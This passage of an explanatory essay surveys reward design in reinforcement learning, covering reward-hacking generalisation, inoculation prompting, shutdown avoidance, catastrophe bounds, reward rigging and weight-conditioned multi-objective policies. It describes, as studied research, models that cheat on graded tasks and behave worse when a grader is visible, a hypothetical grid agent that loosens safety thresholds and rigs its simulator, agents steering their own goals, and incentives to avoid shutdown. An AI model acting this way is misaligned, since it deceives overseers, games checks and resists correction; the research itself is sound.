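If an agent learns to cheat on some tasks, the reward for those tasks doesn't determine how it will behave elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in which training on open reward hacking led to more misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. A later Anthropic experiment, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, found a narrower effect. Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated on many benchmarks and graded tasks, but on requests unrelated to hacking or grading it behaved no worse than the ordinary version. It also refused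 to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet.

This restraint disappeared when the researchers told the model in a prompt that it would be graded and placed a clearly visible grader in its environment. The same model could therefore seem safe or unsafe depending on whether the test looked like a graded task.

Astral Codex Ten also discusses the blogger Nostalgebraist's theory that quick habits needing no reasoning, such as a clickbait writing style, carry over from training to ordinary use, while planned cheating stays confined to graded tasks. The goblin habit, which spread to users who had never chosen the Nerdy personality, would fit this theory. So far the evidence for it is mainly Nostalgebraist's everyday experience with two models, and the broader misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues found is hard to reconcile with it.

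What a model learns from a reward also depends on the training prompt. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to that prompt which permits or requests a behaviour they don't want the model to learn as a general habit. Suppose a model passes a faulty coding test by printing the expected answer instead of solving the problem. If the prompt asked for a proper solution, the reward strengthens a tendency to cheat against instructions. But the same rewarded answer is compatible with following instructions if the prompt said that any way of passing the test was fine. Developers then leave this permission out of the prompt when people use the model.

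Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains the benefit by competition between motivations, since such a prompt lets a well-behaved model earn nearly as much reward as one that pursues reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues consider the method a partial remedy and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour outside training.

A related result comes from training on examples instead of rewards. Astral Codex Ten recounts how Owain Evans and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code, after which it gave dangerous advice and praised Hitler. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a cybersecurity class, the model still learned to write it but did not become malicious in general, because the request gave the code a different meaning.

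### What else a prediction needs

*The behavioral selection model*, from Redwood Research, predicts an AI's learned behaviour from how strongly training selects for a pattern of behaviour and how likely that pattern was to begin with. The formula for a language model's optimal policy combines the same two factors, the reward for an answer and the reference model's probability of giving it.

For a usable prediction, someone would need to specify at least the following besides the reward:

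- the starting policy, and which behaviours it tries often enough for training to strengthen them
- the size of the network, the learning algorithm with its settings, and the length of training (in Hungry Thirsty, changing only the learning rate almost completely reshuffled the ranking of rewards)
- what the agent can observe and how finely it can act
- the training situations, including the wording of prompts and any features that always occur together, like the coin and the right-hand end of the level
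- the situations the agent will face after training, including whether they look graded.

We can sometimes predict more about an agent's behaviour from its environment than from its reward. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that in a range of situations, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off or stay on and do one of three jobs. If we assign a random value to each of the four outcomes, being switched off is the best one a quarter of the time. In the other three-quarters of cases, the robot does best by staying on, even though none of these rewards specifically favours survival. With 99 jobs, the share of cases where staying on is best rises to 99%.

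Turner extends the result to many decision-making procedures that are not optimal. The result still describes the set of possible rewards, and practitioners don't choose from that set at random. They can, for example, reward the robot for accepting a shutdown. But a practitioner who only replaces one job's reward with another's should not expect the robot to respond differently to the off switch.

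## Arguments for and against fixing the reward before training

Most practitioners choose one reward, train one policy on it and put that policy to use. The objections to committing so early fit together into a single argument:

1. An agent's behaviour depends on the trade-off its reward makes between objectives.
2. The designer cannot foresee every setting the agent will work in or every user it will serve.
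3. Correcting the trade-off later requires retraining.
4. The better an agent is at maximising its reward, the more an error in the reward costs.

If all four premises are true, a designer should leave the trade-off open for as long as possible.

### Trade-offs, foresight and retraining

Behaviour depends on some trade-offs much more than on others. The courier robot, for example, took the same route across a wide range of weights. If every weight a reasonable person might choose leads to the same behaviour, the designer loses nothing by picking one before training.

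The argument that designers have limited foresight is harder to dispute. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out that people disagree about values, that priorities change over time, and that the engineers who build a self-driving car are probably neither ethicists nor lawyers. They conclude that we can't expect the people who specify a reward to get it right in one go. More than half of the participants in the Hungry Thirsty study got the reward wrong, even though they had only four numbers to choose. New situations can also raise trade-offs that nobody considered. In one of Vamplew and colleagues' examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. Rewards are easier to specify for narrow tasks such as playing Go, where everyone who builds an agent wants it to win.

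Whether correcting the reward weights requires retraining depends on what reward information the agent receives during training. An ordinary agent receives only the total reward, so it can't calculate the reward its experience would have earned under other weights. An agent that receives each reward term separately can follow the current weights while also learning what would be best under different ones.

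Someone who prefers a fixed reward can also accept that corrections require retraining but argue that retraining is quick enough to be practical. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept part of this argument, noting that a designer can typically patch a reward to rule out any particular failure once somebody has identified it. Retraining a small simulated agent might take an hour. The designer could also train several policies in advance, and for the courier, three would cover every possible weight. But the number of possible weight combinations grows quickly as reward terms are added. If weights add up to 1 and change in steps of 0.1, there are 66 combinations for three terms and 1,001 for five, although many would lead to the same policy.

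Retraining works best when failures are visible, reversible and the same for everyone. It cannot undo a car crash, and it can cost far more for a robot than for a simulated agent. It is also a poor way to serve two passengers who want different things on the same day.

### When a stronger agent makes an error worse

Pan and colleagues' experiments showed that greater capability sometimes makes an error in the reward more harmful. Under stronger assumptions, Marklund and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its reward contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants.

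One example is an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. It is rewarded for reducing outages and for writing code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A capable agent could loosen the thresholds to reduce outages, then alter the simulator so that the code keeps passing. Both changes would raise the reward but risk a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would do little harm, because it would be unlikely to write a change that the operators would accept.

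The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. One is the best average result from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes, such as that of an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The other is the average result when a very capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes, which Marklund and colleagues expect to be much worse. They count an average result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V that lies between the two. To stay above the threshold, the reward must contain at least this much information about the designer's true preferences:

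information ≥ (1/p) · KL(V ‖ q)

Here p is the highest chance a capable agent would have of bringing about any particular outcome if it tried. q is the average true reward from pursuing the unrelated goal, plus half a standard deviation. KL measures the difference between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and q.

The factor 1/p is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the reward has to identify about a million safe outcomes for an average of one to be reachable.

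Suppose V is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. The KL term is then about 4 bits and the total about 4 billion bits. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so the designer would need about 4 billion comparisons. InstructGPT's developers trained its reward model on about 33,000 prompts, although a reward model built from a language model also draws information from what people have written. Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger total, because describing a single outcome of the grid agent's work might take terabytes. But the bound includes only the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

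The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The reward scores outcomes only, and ignores the actions that led to them. Marklund and colleagues call such a reward consequentialist.
- The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected reward.
- The designer's preferences are unrelated to which outcomes are reachable, and the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other.

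The last assumption is the least realistic, since anyone who knows that one blackout is bad can infer that others are too. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version of their result in which the agent generalises perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. They argue that the requirement stays large if outcomes in the same group are about equally reachable. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work, and do not settle when the danger extends to systems whose parameters stay fixed after training, which include many of the agents in use today.

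A second theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However little information the designer can supply, some combination of reward and limit on optimisation lets the agent beat the uninformed baseline, provided some uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The limit is a penalty for departing from a baseline policy, much like the one that keeps a language model close to its reference model. The theorem guarantees that such a combination exists but doesn't provide a way to find one.

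These results support revising the whole reward more than they support making its weights adjustable. Someone who picks one of 1,001 weight combinations supplies at most about 10 bits of information. If the grid agent's reward leaves out the safety thresholds, no weighting of outages against test results will protect them. Marklund and colleagues suggest continually updating the reward while the agent works, using the designer's feedback and the agent's own questions.

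### Testing and responsibility

With a fixed reward, testers have one policy to examine. If users can choose among 1,001 weight combinations and each needs 10,000 test episodes, testers have to run about 10 million episodes. Testing a sample of the combinations might not be enough, because behaviour can change abruptly between two neighbouring ones.

Fixing the trade-off also makes it easier to say who is responsible for it. If a car with a fixed reward drives too fast, its developer chose that behaviour. If the passenger had turned up the weight on speed, the developer could blame the passenger, who could reply that the developer should never have offered that setting.

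Vamplew and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the people who answer for the car once it is on the road may not be the engineers who chose its reward, and that they need to know which trade-offs were available. If an agent is trained on a single combined reward, the only explanation available for a decision is that the chosen action had the highest expected reward. If the agent tracks each objective separately, the explanation can also include what it gave up and what it would have done under another trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the agent learns a set of policies, a person selects one, and a reviewer later checks the results and changes the selection if necessary.

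Fixing the reward before training would make an accident easier to investigate, as long as someone had documented the setting. It would not reduce the amount of testing. A developer could reduce it by offering users only a few settings and testing each one thoroughly.

### Whether a single number is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) seem to offer a more basic defence of a fixed reward. They propose that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as serving to maximise a single reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and perhaps set up a company. Many other rewards would demand similar abilities, so Silver and colleagues suggest that whether intelligence emerges may not depend much on which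 reward the designer picks. They add that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, an attitude to risk or a person's feedback.

This claim is about an agent's abilities, while the argument against fixing the reward early is about how the agent uses them. Two agents might both learn to plan and persuade, one to collect pebbles and the other to clean up beaches. Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all available resources to make paperclips.

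Vamplew and colleagues also dispute that a single number is enough. An agent that maximises a weighted sum will never choose some compromises, such as the courier's middle route when it scored 5.5 for both speed and care. A single number also cannot represent some preferences, such as one that puts safety strictly before everything else. Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a special case, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry.

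The point about compromises holds for weighted sums but not for every single-number reward. A practitioner could reward the courier robot with the lower of its two scores. The fast and careful routes would then earn 2 points each and the middle route 5.5, so the robot would take the middle route.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which goals a single reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them, and prove that a suitable reward exists exactly when the preferences meet five conditions:

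- Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it remains better when both are mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount factor that depends only on that step.

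If only the first four conditions hold, a reward still exists, but it may have to depend on the agent's whole history. Suppose a robot has to water each plant once and can't see which plants it has already watered. A reward that depends only on the latest step is just as high when the robot waters the same plant again.

A customer with ordinary wishes can violate independence. For example, a customer might judge the courier by its average speed and average care over many trips, and count only the lower average. Always taking the fast route scores 2, as does always taking the careful one, but alternating between them averages 6 for both speed and care, so it scores 6. Under independence, a mixture of two equally good options can't be better than either, so no single reward expresses what this customer wants. Putting safety strictly first violates continuity, because no gain in speed makes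 up for even a tiny chance of lower safety. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) highlights goals that people cannot compare at all, which violate completeness. When the goal and environment are simple enough to write out in full, practitioners can check for such problems with the efficient algorithms in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which either construct a suitable reward or show that none exists.

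Both sides make concessions. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how quickly an agent would learn, and they accept that one can construct environments in which it would fail and that separate objectives may suit particular applications. Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single reward is enough for an agent to acquire knowledge, to imitate and to develop a language, though not to use language with the full complexity of human conversation. They acknowledge that evolution, which in their account has one objective, produced animals with many drives, and that an artificial agent might develop several internal rewards from one external reward. They also admit that people may be unable to oversee a superintelligent system even if it keeps its objectives separate.

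Even if Silver and colleagues are right, the designer does not have to fix the reward before training. An agent can learn about speed and care separately and then act on a weighted sum, with weights that someone sets later. Most developers still combine the rewards during training. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) finds that most studies of language models with several objectives reduce those objectives to a single number, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this hides trade-offs that depend on context.

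### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer can also write a reward before training without having the agent take it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. They assume designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they were designing for. The agent should therefore trust the reward in those environments and be unsure about it elsewhere.

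Suppose the designer writes a list of weights w̃, while w* is the list that would express what they really want. The probability of writing w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(c · w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average total of each feature, such as squares of grass crossed, when the robot follows w̃ in the training environment. The product w*·φ̃ is how good that behaviour really is. The number c (the paper uses β) measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, so a high c means that bad choices are very unlikely. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that the true weights are w:

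P(w* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(c · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the written reward. Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over every reward the designer could have written, each with its own φ̃.

For example, suppose the designer can write either "avoid grass" or "ignore grass", and writes "avoid grass". This leads the robot around the grass, while "ignore grass" would lead it across five squares of grass on an otherwise equally good route. If each square of grass really loses the robot 1 point and c is 1, the probability that the designer writes "avoid grass" is 1/(1 + e^−5), or 99%. If grass doesn't matter, the probability is 50%. A robot that initially assigned equal probability to grass being bad and grass not mattering now assigns a 67% probability to grass being bad.

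If the training environment contains no lava, neither written reward leads the robot across any, so the designer is equally likely to have written either one, whatever the true weight on lava is. The robot therefore learns nothing about that true weight, even if the written reward gives lava a weight of zero.

The robot then has to act on this uncertainty. Maximising the expected reward isn't enough, because that amounts to using the average weights and ignoring how uncertain they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of plausible weights w_1, w_2, … and choose the route ξ (xi) that does best in the worst case:

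choose ξ to maximise the minimum over i of w_i·φ(ξ)

where φ(ξ) is the total of each feature along the route. Suppose each step costs 1 point and the weight on a square of lava could equally well be −10 or +10. A direct route takes 6 steps, 2 of them across lava, and a detour takes 10 steps without lava. On average, the direct route scores −6 and the detour −10, so a robot that maximises the average crosses the lava. In the worst case the direct route scores −26, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

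Taking the worst case separately at each step worked much better than taking it once for the whole route. The researchers suspect this is because a limited sample rarely includes a single set of weights that gives every kind of terrain a low reward.

They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map also had 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten about. They measured how often the robot entered a lava square.

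In the simplest version, where the robot could identify each type of terrain, a robot that followed the literal written reward often crossed the lava, while the cautious robot reliably avoided it. In another version, the robot had two sensors whose readings agreed throughout training. During the test, lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. The cautious robot entered the lava less often because it preferred the target on which both sensors agreed.

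The researchers then removed the terrain labels and gave the robot 50 numbers describing each square. When the written reward was a linear function of those numbers, the cautious robot still largely avoided lava. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The method also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold that the designer never mentioned. It needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one, and comparing them requires solving many planning problems. The experiments used simulated designers and a simple model of their errors. A human designer who misunderstands how reward adds up over time may write a reward that fails even in the training environment, and the robot would then draw the wrong conclusions from it.

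### Finding the cases a designer missed

A robot that is unsure what its designer wants could also ask. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the system search for environments in which the designer's answer would be most informative. The designer writes a reward for a few environments, the system proposes another, and the designer revises the reward to work there too. The system chooses the environment M with the largest expected fall in uncertainty:

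value of M = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the designer's answer for M

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, including progress, control effort and distance to other cars. With simulated designers, the method found good rewards faster than choosing environments at random or choosing those with the most obstacles nearby.

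Some of the most useful environments looked easy. On one road with only two other cars, the current reward made the car crash. In several other environments, the car narrowly avoided a collision. These near misses broke none of the researchers' seven rules against collisions, leaving the road, stopping and similar faults, so an automatic test based on those rules would not have flagged them. Crowded roads often revealed nothing new, probably because the designer had already dealt with heavy traffic.

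The researchers also ran a study with 14 robotics experts, who revised their rewards over four rounds. The rewards they wrote with the method led to fewer rule violations on new roads than those written with either alternative. All the experts came from the researchers' own institution, and the driving task was heavily simplified. The method is also limited to environments that the simulator can produce, so if the simulator has no lava, the designer will never get a question about it.

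### Agents that steer what they learn

Both methods assume that the agent has an incentive to learn the right answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how this assumption can fail when an agent learns its reward while maximising it.

In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Becoming a banker is easier, so the banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so it asks the mother to get the higher reward. The child learns nothing from her answer and has in effect chosen its own goal.

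The child will even give up points to do this. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Yet asking the father would have been better by both the banker's standard and the doctor's.

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that rule out different kinds of manipulation. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might learn. It is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change, so that learning only reveals those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenced.

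What the child knows about the parents determines which conditions hold:

| What the child knows | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but might say either | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | No | No |

An agent may still be able to manipulate its goal even when the learning process is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the two goals, so that it wants the other side to win. Whether or not it does this, there is a 50% chance that its goal will be for white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does best by swapping the goals and then losing on purpose, since losing is much easier than winning.

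To stop an agent from influencing the reward it learns, Armstrong and colleagues define the correct reward as the one the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. They compare the reward to an instruction in an envelope. The agent can't influence an instruction that someone wrote an hour ago, but if someone will write it in an hour, the agent can write it first. If the agent must instead follow the instruction that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by forging one.

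They tested this in a small grid containing the parents, some money and a stethoscope. Agents lost 0.1 points for each move. The default policy was to go to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. The table gives each agent's score under the correct reward, and the ordinary agent's score by its own measure.

| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent, own reckoning | Ordinary agent, correct reward | Agent with the fix |
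|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent wasted moves on a question whose answer it already knew, because only asking would set its reward to the banker's. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking them, because each goal counted for half until it asked. It took the money and credited itself with half of the 10 points. In the last case, it asked the father because he was closer, even though only the mother's answer was correct.

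Inverse reward design prevents the robot from rigging what it learns about its reward if all the evidence arrives before the robot starts to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also suggest that the robot ask the designer follow-up questions, which would bring the problem back if it chose them to increase its own reward. The system in He and Dragan's paper chooses questions to reduce uncertainty, so it has no such incentive. The continual updating that Marklund and colleagues recommend is more vulnerable to rigging. Armstrong and colleagues expect that an agent can rig almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs. To make the process uninfluenceable, the designer has to settle a great deal in advance. If the agent learns its reward by asking a parent, for example, the designer has to define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

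Adjustable weights can create the same incentive. Suppose customers choose the courier's weights after talking to it, and its route is scored using those weights. Its best route scores 7 points with equal weights, but 9.2 with a weight of 0.9 on speed. The courier can therefore gain 2.2 points by persuading customers to care more about speed and less about their parcels. If the developer instead draws the weights at random before each training episode and keeps them fixed until it ends, the courier can't raise its score by persuading customers.

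## Policies that take reward weights as an input

Drawing new weights before each training episode is also the usual way to train an agent that people can adjust later. The agent receives the weights as an input, alongside what it observes, and learns to behave differently when they change. Such an agent has a weight-conditioned policy. (Many researchers say "preference-conditioned".)

### Vector rewards and the Pareto front

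To learn this way, the agent needs a separate reward for each objective, so the environment returns a vector reward, which is a list of numbers instead of a single total. A courier robot might get (3, −1) for a step that saves time but jolts the parcel. Adding up each entry over the episode gives one return for speed and another for care. If the weights stay the same throughout the episode, applying them at every step gives the same result as applying them to the final totals.

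Without weights, we can rank some pairs of outcomes but not others. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A route that scores 7 for speed and 7 for care dominates one that scores 5 and 6. If we compare it with a route that scores 10 and 2, neither route dominates the other. The outcomes that no other outcome dominates form the Pareto front. The courier's fast (10, 2), middle (7, 7) and careful (2, 10) routes are all on it.

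### A fourth route that no weights select

Now give the courier a fourth route that scores 4 for speed and 8 for care. It is safer than the middle route and quicker than the careful one, so neither dominates it, and the fast route has a much lower score for care. With weight w on speed and 1 − w on care, its value is

4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

The careful route is worth 10 − 8w, which is more than the fourth route whenever w is below 0.5. The middle route is worth 7, which is more than the fourth route whenever w is above 0.25. At least one of them therefore beats the fourth route at every weight. The fourth route comes closest at w = 0.375, where it is worth 6.5 and the other two are each worth 7.

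On a chart of speed against care, the fourth route lies just below the straight line between the careful and middle routes. A robot that took the careful route on 60% of its trips and the middle route on 40% would average 4 for speed and 8.8 for care. A company with thousands of parcels would prefer that mixture to the fourth route. A customer with a single parcel that needs at least 8 for care would not, because there is a 40% chance that the robot would take the middle route, which scores only 7.

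*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya et al., 2026) notes that weighted sums cannot select outcomes where the front is dented like this. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda et al., 2026) cites a proof that in a standard class of problems the achievable outcomes have no dents. These claims only appear to conflict, because the proof is about average outcomes, and a policy that chooses at random can fill a dent on average.

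To get the fourth route on every trip, the practitioner has to combine the objectives differently. The Tchebycheff method starts from an ideal point, here 10 for both speed and care, and measures how far each route falls short of it. It multiplies the shortfalls by the weights and picks the route whose larger shortfall is smallest. This is the result with a weight of 0.25 on speed and 0.75 on care:

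| Route | Weighted shortfall in speed | Weighted shortfall in care | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Middle | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Careful | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any weight on speed between 0.2 and one-third selects the fourth route.

The method is harder to train with, partly because only the worst objective counts at any moment and a small change can make a different objective the worst. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) reports that fixed versions are often unstable. Its own version uses a smoother formula when the objectives pull the policy in opposite directions and moves towards the exact one when they agree. The ideal point is also unknown in advance. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for weight-conditioned policies, uses the best score so far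 on each objective instead, but warns that training can become unstable when a new best score moves the point.

A practitioner could also set a limit, such as at least 8 for care, and ask for the fastest route that meets it, which would be the fourth. But Ambadkar and colleagues point out that deep reinforcement learning usually enforces limits through a penalty whose weight changes during training, so the agent is again trained on a weighted sum. A courier trained this way might take the careful route on a third of its trips and the middle route on the rest. Its average for care would be exactly 8, but most customers would get 7.

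### One policy or many

A practitioner could train and store a separate policy for each set of weights. But the number of combinations grows quickly with each added objective, and policies for similar weights would mostly learn the same things.

A weight-conditioned policy learns the shared skills once. In experiments by Ambadkar and colleagues, one such network did better than collections of up to 200 networks while using up to 99% fewer parameters. Every method got the same total amount of experience, which put the collections at a disadvantage because they had to divide it among their networks. But testers can examine separate policies individually, and training one can't make another worse.

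### The training loop with weights

The usual starting point is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that trains two networks together. One is the policy, and the other, the value network, predicts the return the policy will collect from each state. The version for several objectives works as follows:

1. Draw a list of weights at random, such as 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for care. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Keep them fixed for the whole episode.
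2. Give the policy the weights together with its observations, and let it act.
3. Record the vector reward for every step, along with the weights.
4. Train the value network to predict a separate return for each objective. This network also needs the weights, because the robot's later driving depends on them.
5. For each action, calculate one advantage per objective, meaning how much better things went than the value network had predicted.
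6. Multiply the advantages by the weights and add them up.
7. Adjust the policy to make actions with a positive total more likely under these weights, and actions with a negative total less likely. Then draw new weights and start again.

Suppose the courier takes a shortcut over cobblestones. The value network predicted 6 more points for speed and 6 for care, but the shortcut leads to 9 and 4, so the advantages are +3 for speed and −2 for care. With weights of 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for care, the weighted total is 2.1 − 0.6 = 1.5, and training makes the shortcut more likely. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the total is 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5, and training makes it less likely. A single network can learn both behaviours because it receives the weights as input.

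PPO learns only from recent experience and then discards it. Other algorithms store old experience, and since the stored rewards are vectors, these algorithms can score the same drive under any weights. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) describes an algorithm that keeps the weights fixed within an episode but draws new ones for every update, so each drive helps train the policy for many trade-offs.

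### Tuning a robot after training

*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) used the PPO version to make a simulated humanoid and a real two-legged robot copy recorded human movements. The robot often can't copy a recording exactly, because the recorded feet slide or sink into the floor, or because some poses would make it fall over. It has to compromise, and the best compromise depends on the movement.

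The reward had seven terms. Six measured how closely the robot matched the recording:

- the upper-body joints
- the lower-body joints
- the ankles
- the positions and angles of the hands and feet
- the orientation of the body
- its velocities.

The seventh term rewarded smoothness by penalising large forces and abrupt changes. Before applying the weights, the researchers multiplied each term by a fixed scale, which differed between the two bodies. For example, the penalty for changing an action between steps had a scale of 1.5 for the robot and 0.00001 for the simulated humanoid. Setting equal weights therefore keeps the balance between terms that the researchers chose through these scales.

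Training ran 8,192 simulations in parallel on one graphics card and took about five days for each body. *MO-Playground* (2026) reports much faster training on a different simulated humanoid with six reward terms, so training time may fall quickly.

When the real robot performed a dance with equal weights, its joints jittered far more than in simulation. Alegre and colleagues kept the same policy but raised the weight on smoothness, and the jitter fell. A double pirouette was harder because no single set of weights worked for the whole movement. The robot needed a high weight on velocity at the start to build up enough spin, and more weight on smoothness at the end to come out of the turn. Finding these weights took about a day of trials on the robot. Tuning would have been impractical if each attempt had required another five days of training.

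During training, though, the weights never changed within an episode. Training therefore never rewarded the policy for preparing for a change, so the person tuning the weights had to time the changes.

The researchers also trained a second policy to choose the weights. It takes the robot's state and the movement to copy as input and sets new weights 50 times a second, while the first policy stays fixed. The second policy's reward is higher when another neural network has more difficulty distinguishing simulated movements from recorded ones. In simulation, the average joint error fell from 10.02 degrees with equal weights to 9.55 degrees with the second policy, an improvement of about 5%. Some of this improvement might be available from a better set of fixed weights, which the comparison didn't include.

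People can inspect the weights that the second policy chooses. During walking it put more weight on the feet, the lower body and smoothness, and its tracking weights rose sharply for two punches in the air. But the designers still had to choose a reward for the second policy, and its choices depended on how they set up the judging network. When that network was given 2 frames at a time instead of 30, the second policy put more weight on velocity.

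### A humanoid that gets up after a fall

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCHC*, trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, to stand up from lying face down and then withstand pushes. Its two weights set how much saving energy and resisting pushes should count. These are the results from 1,000 simulated trials per setting, with an existing fixed-weight method called HoST for comparison:

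| Weight on energy / resisting pushes | Energy used | Still standing after strong pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 / 0.00 | 463 J | 62% |
| 0.75 / 0.25 | 481 J | 68% |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 518 J | 76% |
| 0.25 / 0.75 | 583 J | 92% |
| 0.00 / 1.00 | 666 J | 97% |
| HoST (fixed) | 550 J | 69% |

Both results move in the requested direction at every step, and the equal-weight setting beats HoST on both. But equal changes in the weights produce different amounts of change in behaviour. Moving from the first row to the second gains 6 percentage points, while moving from the third to the fourth gains 16.

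An energy weight of 1 could have taught the robot to stay on the floor. To prevent this, Li and colleagues left the reward for standing up outside the adjustable part:

total advantage = w1 · A(energy) + w2 · A(pushes) + A(standing up)

The user can decide how the robot gets up but not whether it should.

In a second task, walking, average stride length ranged from 0.42 to 0.79 metres, and longer strides made the robot deviate further from its path. For both tasks, Li and colleagues also trained separate policies with fixed weights, which performed about as well as the adjustable policy at the same settings. With the energy-saving setting, the real robot got up with less effort but lost its balance when pushed, while with the other setting it withstood the pushes. The tests on the real robot were demonstrations without success rates. The method is designed mainly for two objectives.

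### Measuring whether the weights control behaviour

AMOR and PCHC both responded to their weights, but a weight-conditioned policy might instead learn one reasonable compromise and ignore the input. Controllability is the degree to which changing the requested weights changes behaviour in the requested direction. The usual measures can miss a complete lack of controllability.

The most common measure is hypervolume. For two objectives, it is the area of the chart, measured from some poor reference point, that contains outcomes the agent can match or beat. Measured from (0, 0), the courier's original three routes cover an area of 61. If a faulty courier took the fast route when the customer asked for care and the careful route when the customer asked for speed, it would produce the same three outcomes, so its hypervolume would also be 61.

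Another measure, expected utility, has the same weakness in the version that de las Heras Molins and colleagues criticise. That version scores the agent on each set of weights by the best outcome it produced under any weights, as if it always chose correctly. Some researchers instead use the outcome the agent produced when given those weights, which would reveal the courier's fault.

To test the measures, de las Heras Molins and colleagues trained three kinds of agent on Tetris, multiplayer Snake, and a simplified battle arena game. The first kind received the reward weights as an input, the second trained on changing weights it could not see, and the third was an ordinary PPO agent with a fixed reward. The researchers trained 30 agents of each kind per game and evaluated the best one. Only the first kind could respond to a request, but the PPO agent had a higher hypervolume in Snake (1.17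 against 1.02) and the battle arena (1.33 against 0.37), as well as the highest expected utility in both games.

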